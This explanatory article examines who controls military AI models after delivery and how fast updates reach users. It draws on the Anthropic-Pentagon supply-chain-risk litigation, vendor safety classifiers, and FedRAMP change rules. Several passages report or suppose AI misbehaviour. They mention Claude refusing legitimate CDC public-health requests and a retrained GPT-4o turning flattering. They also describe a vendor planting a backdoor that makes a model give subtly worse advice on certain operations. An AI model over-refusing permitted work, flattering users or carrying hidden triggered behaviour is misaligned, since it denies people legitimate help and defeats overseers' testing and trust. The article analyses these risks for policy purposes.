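The published accounts of the classified agreements concentrate on safeguards and permitted uses. They contain much less about updates.

OpenAI's February 2026 agreement leaves the most control with the vendor, at least as the company describes it. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software and will not install its models on edge devices (computers in the field or aboard a weapon) or supply a version without safety training. OpenAI argues that running its own classifiers lets it verify independently that the department isn't using the models for domestic mass surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

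OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", with some named exclusions. OpenAI says the exclusions refer to surveillance and weapons law as it stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen them. The company says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that it does not expect to do so. The clauses it has published do not specify who would decide whether the terms had been broken, or how much warning the military would get before losing the service.

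OpenAI seems to have accepted looser terms for the unclassified ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The department got OpenAI to lift many of its usual usage restrictions, although some safeguards remained, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI describes safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses".

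Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon on April 27, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google confirmed that it had amended its contract and would give the Pentagon API access. The contract is not public, so this account of its important terms relies on a report in The Information that other outlets have repeated. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the deal as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The terms also prevent Google from vetoing how the government uses its models, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*.

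Both sides agree in the Google contract that the system is not meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control, according to PYMNTS. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Fortune (2026). If Turner has read the terms correctly, Google cannot enforce these limits.

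Google's terms give the government limited control over the model. Relaxing a safety filter doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights, and changing those would take a new version of the model. A clause against vetoes removes Google's right to refuse a use, but not its technical ability to interfere. Whoever runs the servers can still shut them down, deliberately or through a bad update. The public accounts don't identify who operates the servers for Google's classified service.

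### How a vendor cuts off a military customer

Microsoft has withdrawn hosted services from part of a foreign military. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review on August 15. On September 25, it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

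In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms forbid this use. Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, it did not read the unit's data. It reviewed its own accounts, contracts and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. The company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

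Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. In *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch called the decision an important first step. It and five partner organizations asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributed to abuses. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that an earlier review, which Microsoft had commissioned, reported in May that there was no evidence to date that the company's technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

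The withdrawal may have achieved less than it seemed to. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer them to Amazon. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian's request for comment. A customer that loses access to a hosted model can't move it to another cloud this way, because it can't copy the weights. It has to find another supplier and adapt its software to a different model.

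A vendor may also cut off service because of a government order. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organizations could use. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it could not check users' nationality in real time. After the government gave its approval on June 26, some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

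Anthropic's account does not mention military users, but the case should worry any allied force that relies on an American hosted model. One US government order made both models unavailable worldwide, which neither Anthropic nor its customers had chosen.

### A safeguard or a private veto?

One argument for leaving control with vendors is that they can correct faults as well as stop misuse. OpenAI was able to soften GPT-4o's behavior overnight because it controlled the system prompt, and xAI could take Grok offline for everyone at once. A commander might reasonably want the same ability if a model began giving dangerous advice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) made a similar point, that OpenAI's cloud-only deployment makes a system easier to control or cut off if something goes wrong. However, the vendors, or somebody working for them, had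 caused the problems with GPT-4o and Grok.

A vendor can act against misuse only if it can detect it. Microsoft's terms forbade mass surveillance, and the company had the power to enforce them, but it relied on a newspaper's reporting to know where to look. OpenAI's plan to use classifiers and security-cleared staff directly addresses this weakness and is probably the best argument for the company's approach. No public evidence yet shows how well the plan works inside a classified network.

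The Pentagon's objection is about who gets to decide. Emil Michael, its technology chief, has said that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company", in a remark that Toh and Mullins quote. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put it more angrily when he ordered the break with Anthropic, promising that troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Other military officials argue that if a use is legal, a company has no business adding rules of its own. (The government also made a version of this argument in court about Claude, which was a delivered model and raises different questions.)

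The objection is strongest against a sudden cut-off. Hegseth allowed six months for moving to another provider, and in late October Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had stopped depending on Anthropic's technology. If a vendor disabled a hosted model overnight, units that had built their work around it could not replace it as quickly. Having several suppliers only reduces this danger, because software and habits built around one model don't automatically transfer to another. An elected government also answers to voters and courts for how it uses force, in a way that a software company does not.

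The objection is a weaker argument against vendors having any control at all. A government can insist that a company not interrupt lawful operations and still want that company to fix a broken update at any hour. It can ask for notice of changes, a minimum period before the company withdraws service, and a right to return to the previous version. None of these requires the government to take over the safety filters, as Google's reported terms partly allow it to do.

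If the government controls the filters, it also controls one of the few outside checks on its own use of the model. People who trust existing law and military oversight will see little loss in that. Turner and other critics of the Google deal do not share that trust, so better engineering will not resolve their disagreement with the Pentagon.

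## Can a vendor change a model after it has been delivered to a government?

A vendor cannot change a model after delivery if it hands over a fixed copy of the weights and keeps no connection to that copy. The vendor still influences what the government gets, because it trained that model and will train the next one.

The most detailed public evidence comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on March 9, 2026. The Defense Department had to explain how it thought the company might interfere with Claude on military networks, and Anthropic had to describe how Claude got there and what the company could do to it afterward.

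### Two restrictions and a deadline

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted a contract that let it and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On February 27, the day of President Trump's ban on its technology, Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The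 department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one case, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other.

### What the department feared

The department based its technical case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who also negotiated with Anthropic on its behalf. He dated the memorandum March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement.

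Michael described three technical dangers. Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. Claude might also "drift", by which he meant that it could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Finally, the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. (A backdoor in a model is hidden behavior that a particular input sets off.)

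Much of the memo was about the company's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, took the dispute to the press, and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this last complaint referred to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

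If the contract had required officers to telephone Anthropic, the company could have delayed an operation without any access to the model. That is a real form of control, but it differs from being able to switch the model off, because an officer could have ignored the contract and carried on without any software at Anthropic stopping him.

### What Anthropic delivered

The department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Judge Lin compared it with the commercial version of Claude, which has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, real-time safeguards detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and customers agree to a usage policy.

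Claude Gov had much weaker outside controls. Its safeguard scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores, but it could not block an answer or affect the model's behavior, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always forbidden the two disputed uses, but only as a term of the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this ban and could not directly see how the department used the model.

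Nothing would therefore have alerted Anthropic if someone in the department had asked Claude Gov for help with a forbidden use. The model might still have refused because of its training. Judge Lin's order does not establish whether Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse either of the disputed uses, a question that matters for the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered Michael's technical claims in a declaration to the court. He wrote that Anthropic loses all access at the handover, so it cannot disable Claude mid-operation. A deployed model is also static, so it cannot drift, degrade or change on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company might patch a word processor. To change what Claude does, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

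A model can "drift" in a legitimate sense even when its weights do not change. It learns nothing about events after its training, so its answers about an enemy's equipment can go out of date. The documents and databases connected to it can also change. But neither gives the vendor any control, and Michael's complaint was that Anthropic itself would introduce the new data.

The answer to the claim about backdoors is less complete and depends on testing. Outside cloud providers and the department run security tests on each new Claude model and evaluate it independently before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise this work, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests. The department therefore makes the final decision on whether to deploy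 a new version. Whether such tests would expose deliberately hidden behavior is a harder technical question, but the department offered no evidence that its own tests were too weak to do so.

The evidence that Anthropic had no live access is about as good as it could be without an independent inspection. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, since it estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But the department and its contractors ran the systems and could have contradicted Ramasamy with a log, a network connection or a vendor account, and they did not. The department also said it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it never claimed to have found any.

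The evidence from Claude Gov covers only one arrangement. Another vendor's contract could allow remote maintenance, and OpenAI says that it runs the safety software for its own classified service. A government that wants the protection Claude Gov offered has to check that its contract and its network both prevent the vendor from accessing the model.

### From live interference to a poisoned replacement

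The government's argument changed within a week. In a declaration of March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the final judgment stage, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" and deliver a "poisoned" version.

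Judge Lin took the department's changing explanations as a sign that it had chosen its conclusion first and looked for reasons later, and the timing of the memo supports her interpretation. But the later argument is much stronger on engineering grounds than the one it replaced.

Interfering with a running model requires a way to reach it. If the model is on a network with no outside connection, someone has to carry the harmful command inside. A tampered replacement model avoids this obstacle because the department installs it. If a vendor trained its next model to give slightly worse advice whenever a request mentioned a certain kind of operation, that behavior would already be in the weights at delivery, and cutting off the vendor's access would not remove it. An officer who noticed a bad answer would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

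The argument is still a poor reason for emergency action against one company. The department had already tested the models it was using, and it did not dispute that it controlled when any later Anthropic model went into service. If it distrusted the next version, it could keep the old one or change vendors through normal purchasing. Judge Lin therefore found nothing urgent enough to justify blacklisting Anthropic before the company could respond.

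The danger was not unique to Anthropic. The judge wrote that many of the department's technology vendors "could update their systems to attempt to introduce unwanted functions without detection". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining concern was that it distrusted the company, but it had not identified any attempt or plan by Anthropic to interfere.

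Her point is more reassuring about Anthropic than about military AI in general. If many vendors could tamper with an update, the vendors whose models replaced Claude have the same opportunity. Removing Anthropic eliminates one company that the department thinks might have a motive, but it does not make the next vendor's weights any easier to inspect.

### Two courts and two statutes

Judge Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010 to protect defense systems from attack through the global technology trade. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. She read it as a law against covert acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in contract talks and in public, and she found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that it would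 commit sabotage.

Judge Lin thought the government's own behavior did not fit a genuine fear of poisoned software. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, and according to press reports cited in the case, the National Security Agency began deploying it.

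She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained only unsupported statements that they were not. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company due process. Anthropic lost one claim, about the president's powers. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor instead of Claude.

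The D.C. Circuit was considering 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. In April, the court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while the lawsuit went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might be enough to justify the designation.

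On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas, who wrote the opinion, held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It considered the procedural flaws harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed the decision. Judge Lin had refused to assume that when considering the parallel designation.

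Much of the disagreement between the two rulings comes from the wording of the statutes. The 2018 law covers sabotage but also has a broader phrase, "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, quoting Anthropic's later petition, reports that in the majority's reading, to manipulate means to "arrange, operate, or control", and the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

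If that is the test, a vendor can manipulate a model without live access or a hostile motive. A company that trains a model to refuse certain military requests has arranged how the model works, and it did so before delivery. That training can count as manipulation even if the company announced it and believed it made the model safer.

The reading fits a refusal built into the model's weights better than it fits the two restrictions in dispute. On the evidence before Judge Lin, those restrictions were promises in a contract, which Anthropic could not enforce on the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless agreed with the Pentagon that the company's safety restrictions could compromise military operations, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A contract term could compromise an operation if commanders obeyed it or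 argued about it at a bad moment. But that danger comes from the agreement, and the department could have ended the danger by refusing to sign a new agreement.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. This almost certainly should read "did not", because the printed version would be a reason to join the majority, and Anthropic cites her opinion in support of its case. If so, she and Judge Lin reached the same basic conclusion under different laws, that the conduct the department complained about was not what Congress meant by a supply chain risk.

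On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the majority had read a statute "aimed at hostile foreign actors" as presumptively covering every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but the one under the older law does not.

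The majority's approach makes some practical sense, because an officer whose request the model refuses is stuck, whatever the vendor's reasons. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute made a similar point after Judge Lin's ruling. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer agreed with Judge Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but he thought a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

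Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) makes the fair point that the company never disputed the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. A department that dislikes a vendor's limits can buy something else. A definition that ignores motive wrongly groups limits the vendor has announced with limits it has concealed. A buyer can test for an announced limit, negotiate over it or decline to buy, but it can't do any of these about a limit it doesn't know exists, so concealed limits are the stronger case for a special security power.

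### What training leaves in the weights

In 2025, limits that Anthropic had placed on Claude led it to refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows that a vendor's earlier choices can hinder a government even if the vendor does not interfere. The CDC was using the commercial Claude, not Claude Gov, but the government still repeatedly cited the incident in its briefs against Anthropic. Nothing in the record before Judge Lin suggested that Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or that the CDC was unhappy with how the company dealt with them.

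The episode is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, and better evidence that a model built for the general public may suit a specialist agency badly. The court record does not describe the refused prompts, but a public health agency asks about dangerous pathogens as part of its ordinary work, and its questions can look much like ones a vendor would rather not answer for a stranger.

Anthropic made the model usable for the CDC's mission by working with the government and outside partners. It could do this because the CDC's model was not a sealed copy on a classified network.

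A vendor that has no access to a delivered model can't interfere with it, but this also makes the model harder to fix quickly. If analysts on a classified network found that Claude Gov would not do part of their job, the contractor could try rewriting the system prompt, because clearer instructions about who is asking and why sometimes prevent a mistaken refusal. If that failed, Anthropic would have to train a new version, and the cloud provider and the department would have to test it before anyone could use it.

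Besides refusals, training shapes which sources a model trusts, how confident it sounds and when it warns the reader. A model can also pick up skewed or mistaken judgments from its training data that nobody at the vendor chose. Judge Lin noted that this is true of language models in general, and added that the risks grow when a model acts with little human supervision. All of these tendencies are in the weights the vendor delivers. An analyst will notice a refusal at once, but may never notice that a model slightly underrates one kind of report.

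Claude Gov is an example of a vendor training a model differently for a government. Anthropic offered dedicated models because its commercial product did not fit national security work. The department benefited from Anthropic's control over training in that case, and its complaint in 2026 was about who should decide how much a model is tailored to the government's needs.

### What a government can change itself

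After delivery, a government and its contractors control most of the system around the weights.

| Part of the system | Who can change it after delivery? | What does a change take? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The contractor or the government, depending on their contract | Editing text |
| Filters and monitoring | Whoever runs the platform | Changing settings or installing other software |
| Connected documents and tools | The contractor or the government | Adding, correcting or disconnecting them |
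| Model version | The government, from what vendors supply | Testing and approving a new model, or keeping the old one |
| Weights | The vendor, by supplying a new model; the government, if it has the right and the means to retrain | Training, then new tests |

In the first four rows, a government has a lot of practical control, including the ability to refuse an update. The poisoned new version of Claude that the government's lawyers warned about would have needed the department's approval.

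Changing the weights is harder. An office that downloads an open model can usually retrain it on its own examples if it has the chips and staff. A proprietary model's license may forbid this. Retraining can also have unintended effects on behavior, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became too flattering. A defense office that trained its model to stop refusing certain requests might also make it too ready to agree with a commander, so the office would have to test for much more than whether the refusals had stopped.

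The Pentagon has reportedly planned to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. From real intelligence reports, a model would learn abbreviations, equipment and habits of judgment that are missing from public text. But training would also store some of the classified information in the model's weights, which doesn't happen when a system retrieves a secret document for a single prompt.

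The file would then need the same protection as the documents. A user might also be able to extract facts they were not cleared to read, since a model does not store each fact in a separate place where access can be restricted. Keeping different models for different groups of users is one way to avoid this, but it means more versions to test and maintain.

Training models on classified data would also give vendors a new role in shaping models for classified use. If a company's engineers did the training inside a secure facility, they would help decide how the model behaves, even though the company would still have no remote access to the finished model. Fewer people would be able to notice a fault, because only those with the right clearances could use the model.

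A vendor also has influence after delivery because it controls the next model. The department kept using Claude for months after the break with Anthropic, but it could not make the company's next model itself. If a vendor stops supplying new versions, the old one keeps working but gradually falls behind what other armed forces can buy.

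## How fast does an update reach every military user?

A change to a hosted model's system prompt or safety filter can reach every user within minutes. New weights have usually taken months to reach the US military, because several organizations have to act after the vendor releases them and before officers can use them. That delay gives people time to catch a bad update, but it also holds up good ones.

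### The path of a new model

Updates reach users fastest through a commercial API, because the vendor loads the new weights onto its own servers and sends requests there. Customers who request the model by a general name get the new version at once, and those who pinned a version get it when they change the name in their software. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

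A government-cloud service takes more steps. Suppose an office wants to use a new OpenAI model through Bedrock, Amazon's model service, in the company's GovCloud region:

1. OpenAI releases the model.
2. Amazon adds it to the Bedrock catalog.
3. Amazon installs it in GovCloud and finds enough chips to run it there.
4. Security reviewers check that the service still meets the standard for its Impact Level.
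5. The office's own authorizing official accepts the risk of using it with the office's data.
6. The office tests its prompts and tools with the new model and then switches its application over.

Some of these steps can overlap, and an existing authorization may already cover the new model. Even after months of review, an administrator of a shared portal like GenAI.mil could move every user to the new model on the same morning by changing one setting.

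Two offices on the same cloud may also get a model at different times. In Azure Government, Microsoft first offers a new model as a shared service, then as reserved capacity, and finally in individual regions as it retires older models to free up room.

With a delivered model, the cloud provider and the Defense Department test each new version before anyone installs it. Installation is easier than testing. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

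A government that holds the weights can download an open model on the day of its release, but its own staff then have to test the file, approve it and copy it to every site. Each air-gapped network needs a separate delivery, so an update may arrive on different dates, and some sites may miss it altogether. Armed forces have not published figures on how long this takes.

In all four arrangements, changes to prompts and filters take fewer steps to reach users than changes to weights. On a hosted service, the operator edits one central copy and the next request uses it. With delivered or government-held weights, the contractor or the government can make the edit just as quickly, but has to repeat it at each installation.

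### Permission before a change, or notice afterward

FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government agencies, loosened its rules on updates in 2026. Under the process it is phasing out, agency officials had to approve all but routine changes, which gave providers a reason to keep a separate government version of their service and improve it less often. In February, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could notify agencies of changes without first asking permission. FedRAMP wants most providers authorized under its established process to adopt the new rules by the end of the year.

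The notice a customer gets depends on the kind of change, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

| Kind of change | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Tuning performance settings, or normal fixes to code | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
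| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that affects federal data in a new way | Initial plans 30 business days before, final plans 10 business days before |
| Emergency | Any significant change during an incident | Afterward |

A new model in an approved service can therefore go live up to two weeks before the provider has to tell its customers. OpenAI released and withdrew the flawed GPT-4o update in about five days. If something similar happened in a government service under these rules, customers could receive the notice after the provider had withdrawn the update.

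Under FedRAMP's rules, the provider classifies each change itself, although it must keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. The classification depends mainly on how a change affects security and customers' responsibilities, and a system prompt edit that makes the answers worse may affect neither. The rules give no example involving a system prompt. A few lines of text were enough to make Grok praise Hitler, but a provider could plausibly count a prompt edit as a normal fix and send no notice.

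Providers have been able to use the rules since July 4, 2026, and those authorized under the established process must follow them from January 2027, with a grace period until June. The rules alone don't determine what happens in defense, because DISA, which authorizes cloud services for the Defense Department, can require more of a service that holds military data. A military office can also negotiate longer notice in its contract.

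### Thirty days from public release

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants new models to arrive much faster than in the past. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release". The memorandum makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. It also lists authorizations, testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to deployment, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute.

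The aim was ambitious by the department's past standards. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced on May 23 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama 3 models could handle controlled unclassified information in GovCloud. All four were about a year old, and Anthropic had released Claude 4 the day before.

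Newer models have moved faster, but few have come close to 30 days. AWS (2026) made GPT-5.4 available in GovCloud on June 3, 90 days after its public release on March 5. Open models took longer. OpenAI published its gpt-oss weights in August 2025, so anyone with suitable computers could have downloaded them almost nine months before AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced their arrival in GovCloud on April 29, 2026.

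| Model or service | Starting point | Arrival | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Version of March 2024 | Approval for IL4 and IL5 on Bedrock, May 2025 | About 14 months |
| gpt-oss | Public release, August 2025 | AWS GovCloud, April 2026 | Almost 9 months |
| GPT-5.2 | Public release, December 2025 | Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds, January 2026 | Less than 2 months |
| GPT-5.4 | Public release, March 2026 | AWS GovCloud, June 2026 | 90 days |
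| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement, February 2026 | Launch, August 2026 | 203 days |

These are only the cases with public dates, and they do not all measure the same thing. A model can appear in a government catalog before any military office has permission to use it. The memorandum also does not define "deployed", so the department could claim success when the first office gets a model or only when everyone has it.

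GPT-5.2 came closest to the target, even though it was on classified networks, where one would expect the longest wait. The same company's unclassified government cloud was further behind. In mid-June 2026, the newest OpenAI model Microsoft listed for Azure Government was a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1. So secrecy alone doesn't explain the delays. The provider also has to decide which models to offer in each cloud and find computers to run them.

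Google gave GenAI.mil users Gemini 3.1 Pro while it was still in preview, but Microsoft does not deliver preview models to Azure Government. An office that wants the newest model will prefer Google's approach, while one that wants a model other customers have tried for a few months may prefer Microsoft's.

A new service can take much longer to arrive than a new model, as ChatGPT on GenAI.mil shows. OpenAI announced the plan on February 9, and DefenseScoop reported the launch on August 31, after "months of security testing", according to the news site Defense One. An earlier report had given early July as the launch date. The department had to build a separate environment as well as check the model, so the next version should arrive sooner. But ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, and if OpenAI released that version along with the rest of GPT-5.4, the model was already nearly six months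 old.

Companies report a much bigger improvement on classified networks. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report from May 2026, says that, according to newer AI suppliers, joining Secret and Top Secret systems now takes under three months, down from 18 months or longer. The change is probably real, because the department urgently needed replacements for Claude. But the suppliers had just won the work, and the report does not specify when the three months began or whether they ended with approval or with people using the product. Adding a new supplier is also a different job from updating a model already on the network, and no comparable figure for updates is public.

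### When a provider retires the old model

A government office can decline a new model for a while, but on a hosted service the vendor eventually retires the old one, so the update also reaches users who never asked for it.

In Azure Government, Microsoft keeps a model's weights fixed once it is generally available and promises that security patches will not affect its answers. It normally retires the model 18 months after its launch in the commercial cloud, though some last longer, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which is due to retire in October 2027. A model that reaches Azure Government late is therefore available there for less time. Microsoft still labeled GPT-5.1 as new in Azure Government in late April 2026 and plans to retire it in May 2027. An office that adopted it that spring would have about a year before it had to switch models again.

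Customers can try a replacement model in Microsoft's commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, but in the government cloud they get only about 30 days. An office with controlled data can't use that data in the commercial cloud, so it has about a month to test the replacement with it. Microsoft will delay the old model's retirement if necessary to preserve those 30 days.

What happens when a model is retired depends on how the office buys the service. Microsoft automatically upgrades standard deployments, region by region, where the replacement is available. When it retired a version of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it moved customers on standard deployments to GPT-4.1. Customers with reserved capacity are not upgraded automatically, and their requests start to fail if they do nothing. Microsoft notifies the owners of the cloud subscription 60 and 30 days ahead, so an officer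 who uses an application built on the model will hear about the change only if somebody passes the message on.

Amazon never migrates customers between models automatically. For models launched before September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months in the catalog and at least six months' notice before removal, although the vendor can raise the price for the last three months. For later models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice period at six months or 45 days, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception. Amazon runs the service, but the model follows OpenAI's own retirement terms, which include exceptions for safety or compliance, so OpenAI can decide when to retire it.

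Under Amazon's policy, once a model enters its notice period, a customer who hasn't used it for 15 days may lose access. A military office that keeps an application in reserve for a crisis could therefore lose access to its model months before the retirement date. To avoid this, the office would have to send the model an occasional request or switch to another model early.

Claude 3 Haiku went through the full cycle of approval and retirement in GovCloud. The version dates from March 2024, and defense offices got approval to use it with controlled data in May 2025. Amazon announced in March 2026 that it would retire the model, and removed it on September 10. The offices waited for approval for almost half of the model's 30-month life and had to plan for its removal during the last six months.

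The holder of delivered or government-held weights can keep running the model for as long as the license allows and the hardware works, and nobody outside can retire it. This is an advantage for a system that needs years of testing, but it also means no deadline forces anyone to replace a model that has become unsafe or badly out of date.

### What it took to remove Claude

The removal of Claude is the best public test of how fast the department can change a model its software and staff depend on. On March 6, 2026, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only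 for critical work with no viable alternative.

Joe Saunders, chief executive of the security contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Maven contained prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. One official said some staff had meanwhile gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel.

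The department beat Saunders's estimate, if its officials are right. On day 188, Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that an estimated 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of September. In October, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael did not explain what he was counting. The amount of work left for the final weeks could vary widely depending on whether he meant users, applications or requests, and the hardest systems to move tend to come last.

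The change took about seven months to finish, although its central step takes minutes. The rest of the time went on approvals, rebuilding software and getting people used to the new models. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office in the department "takes months and months and months".

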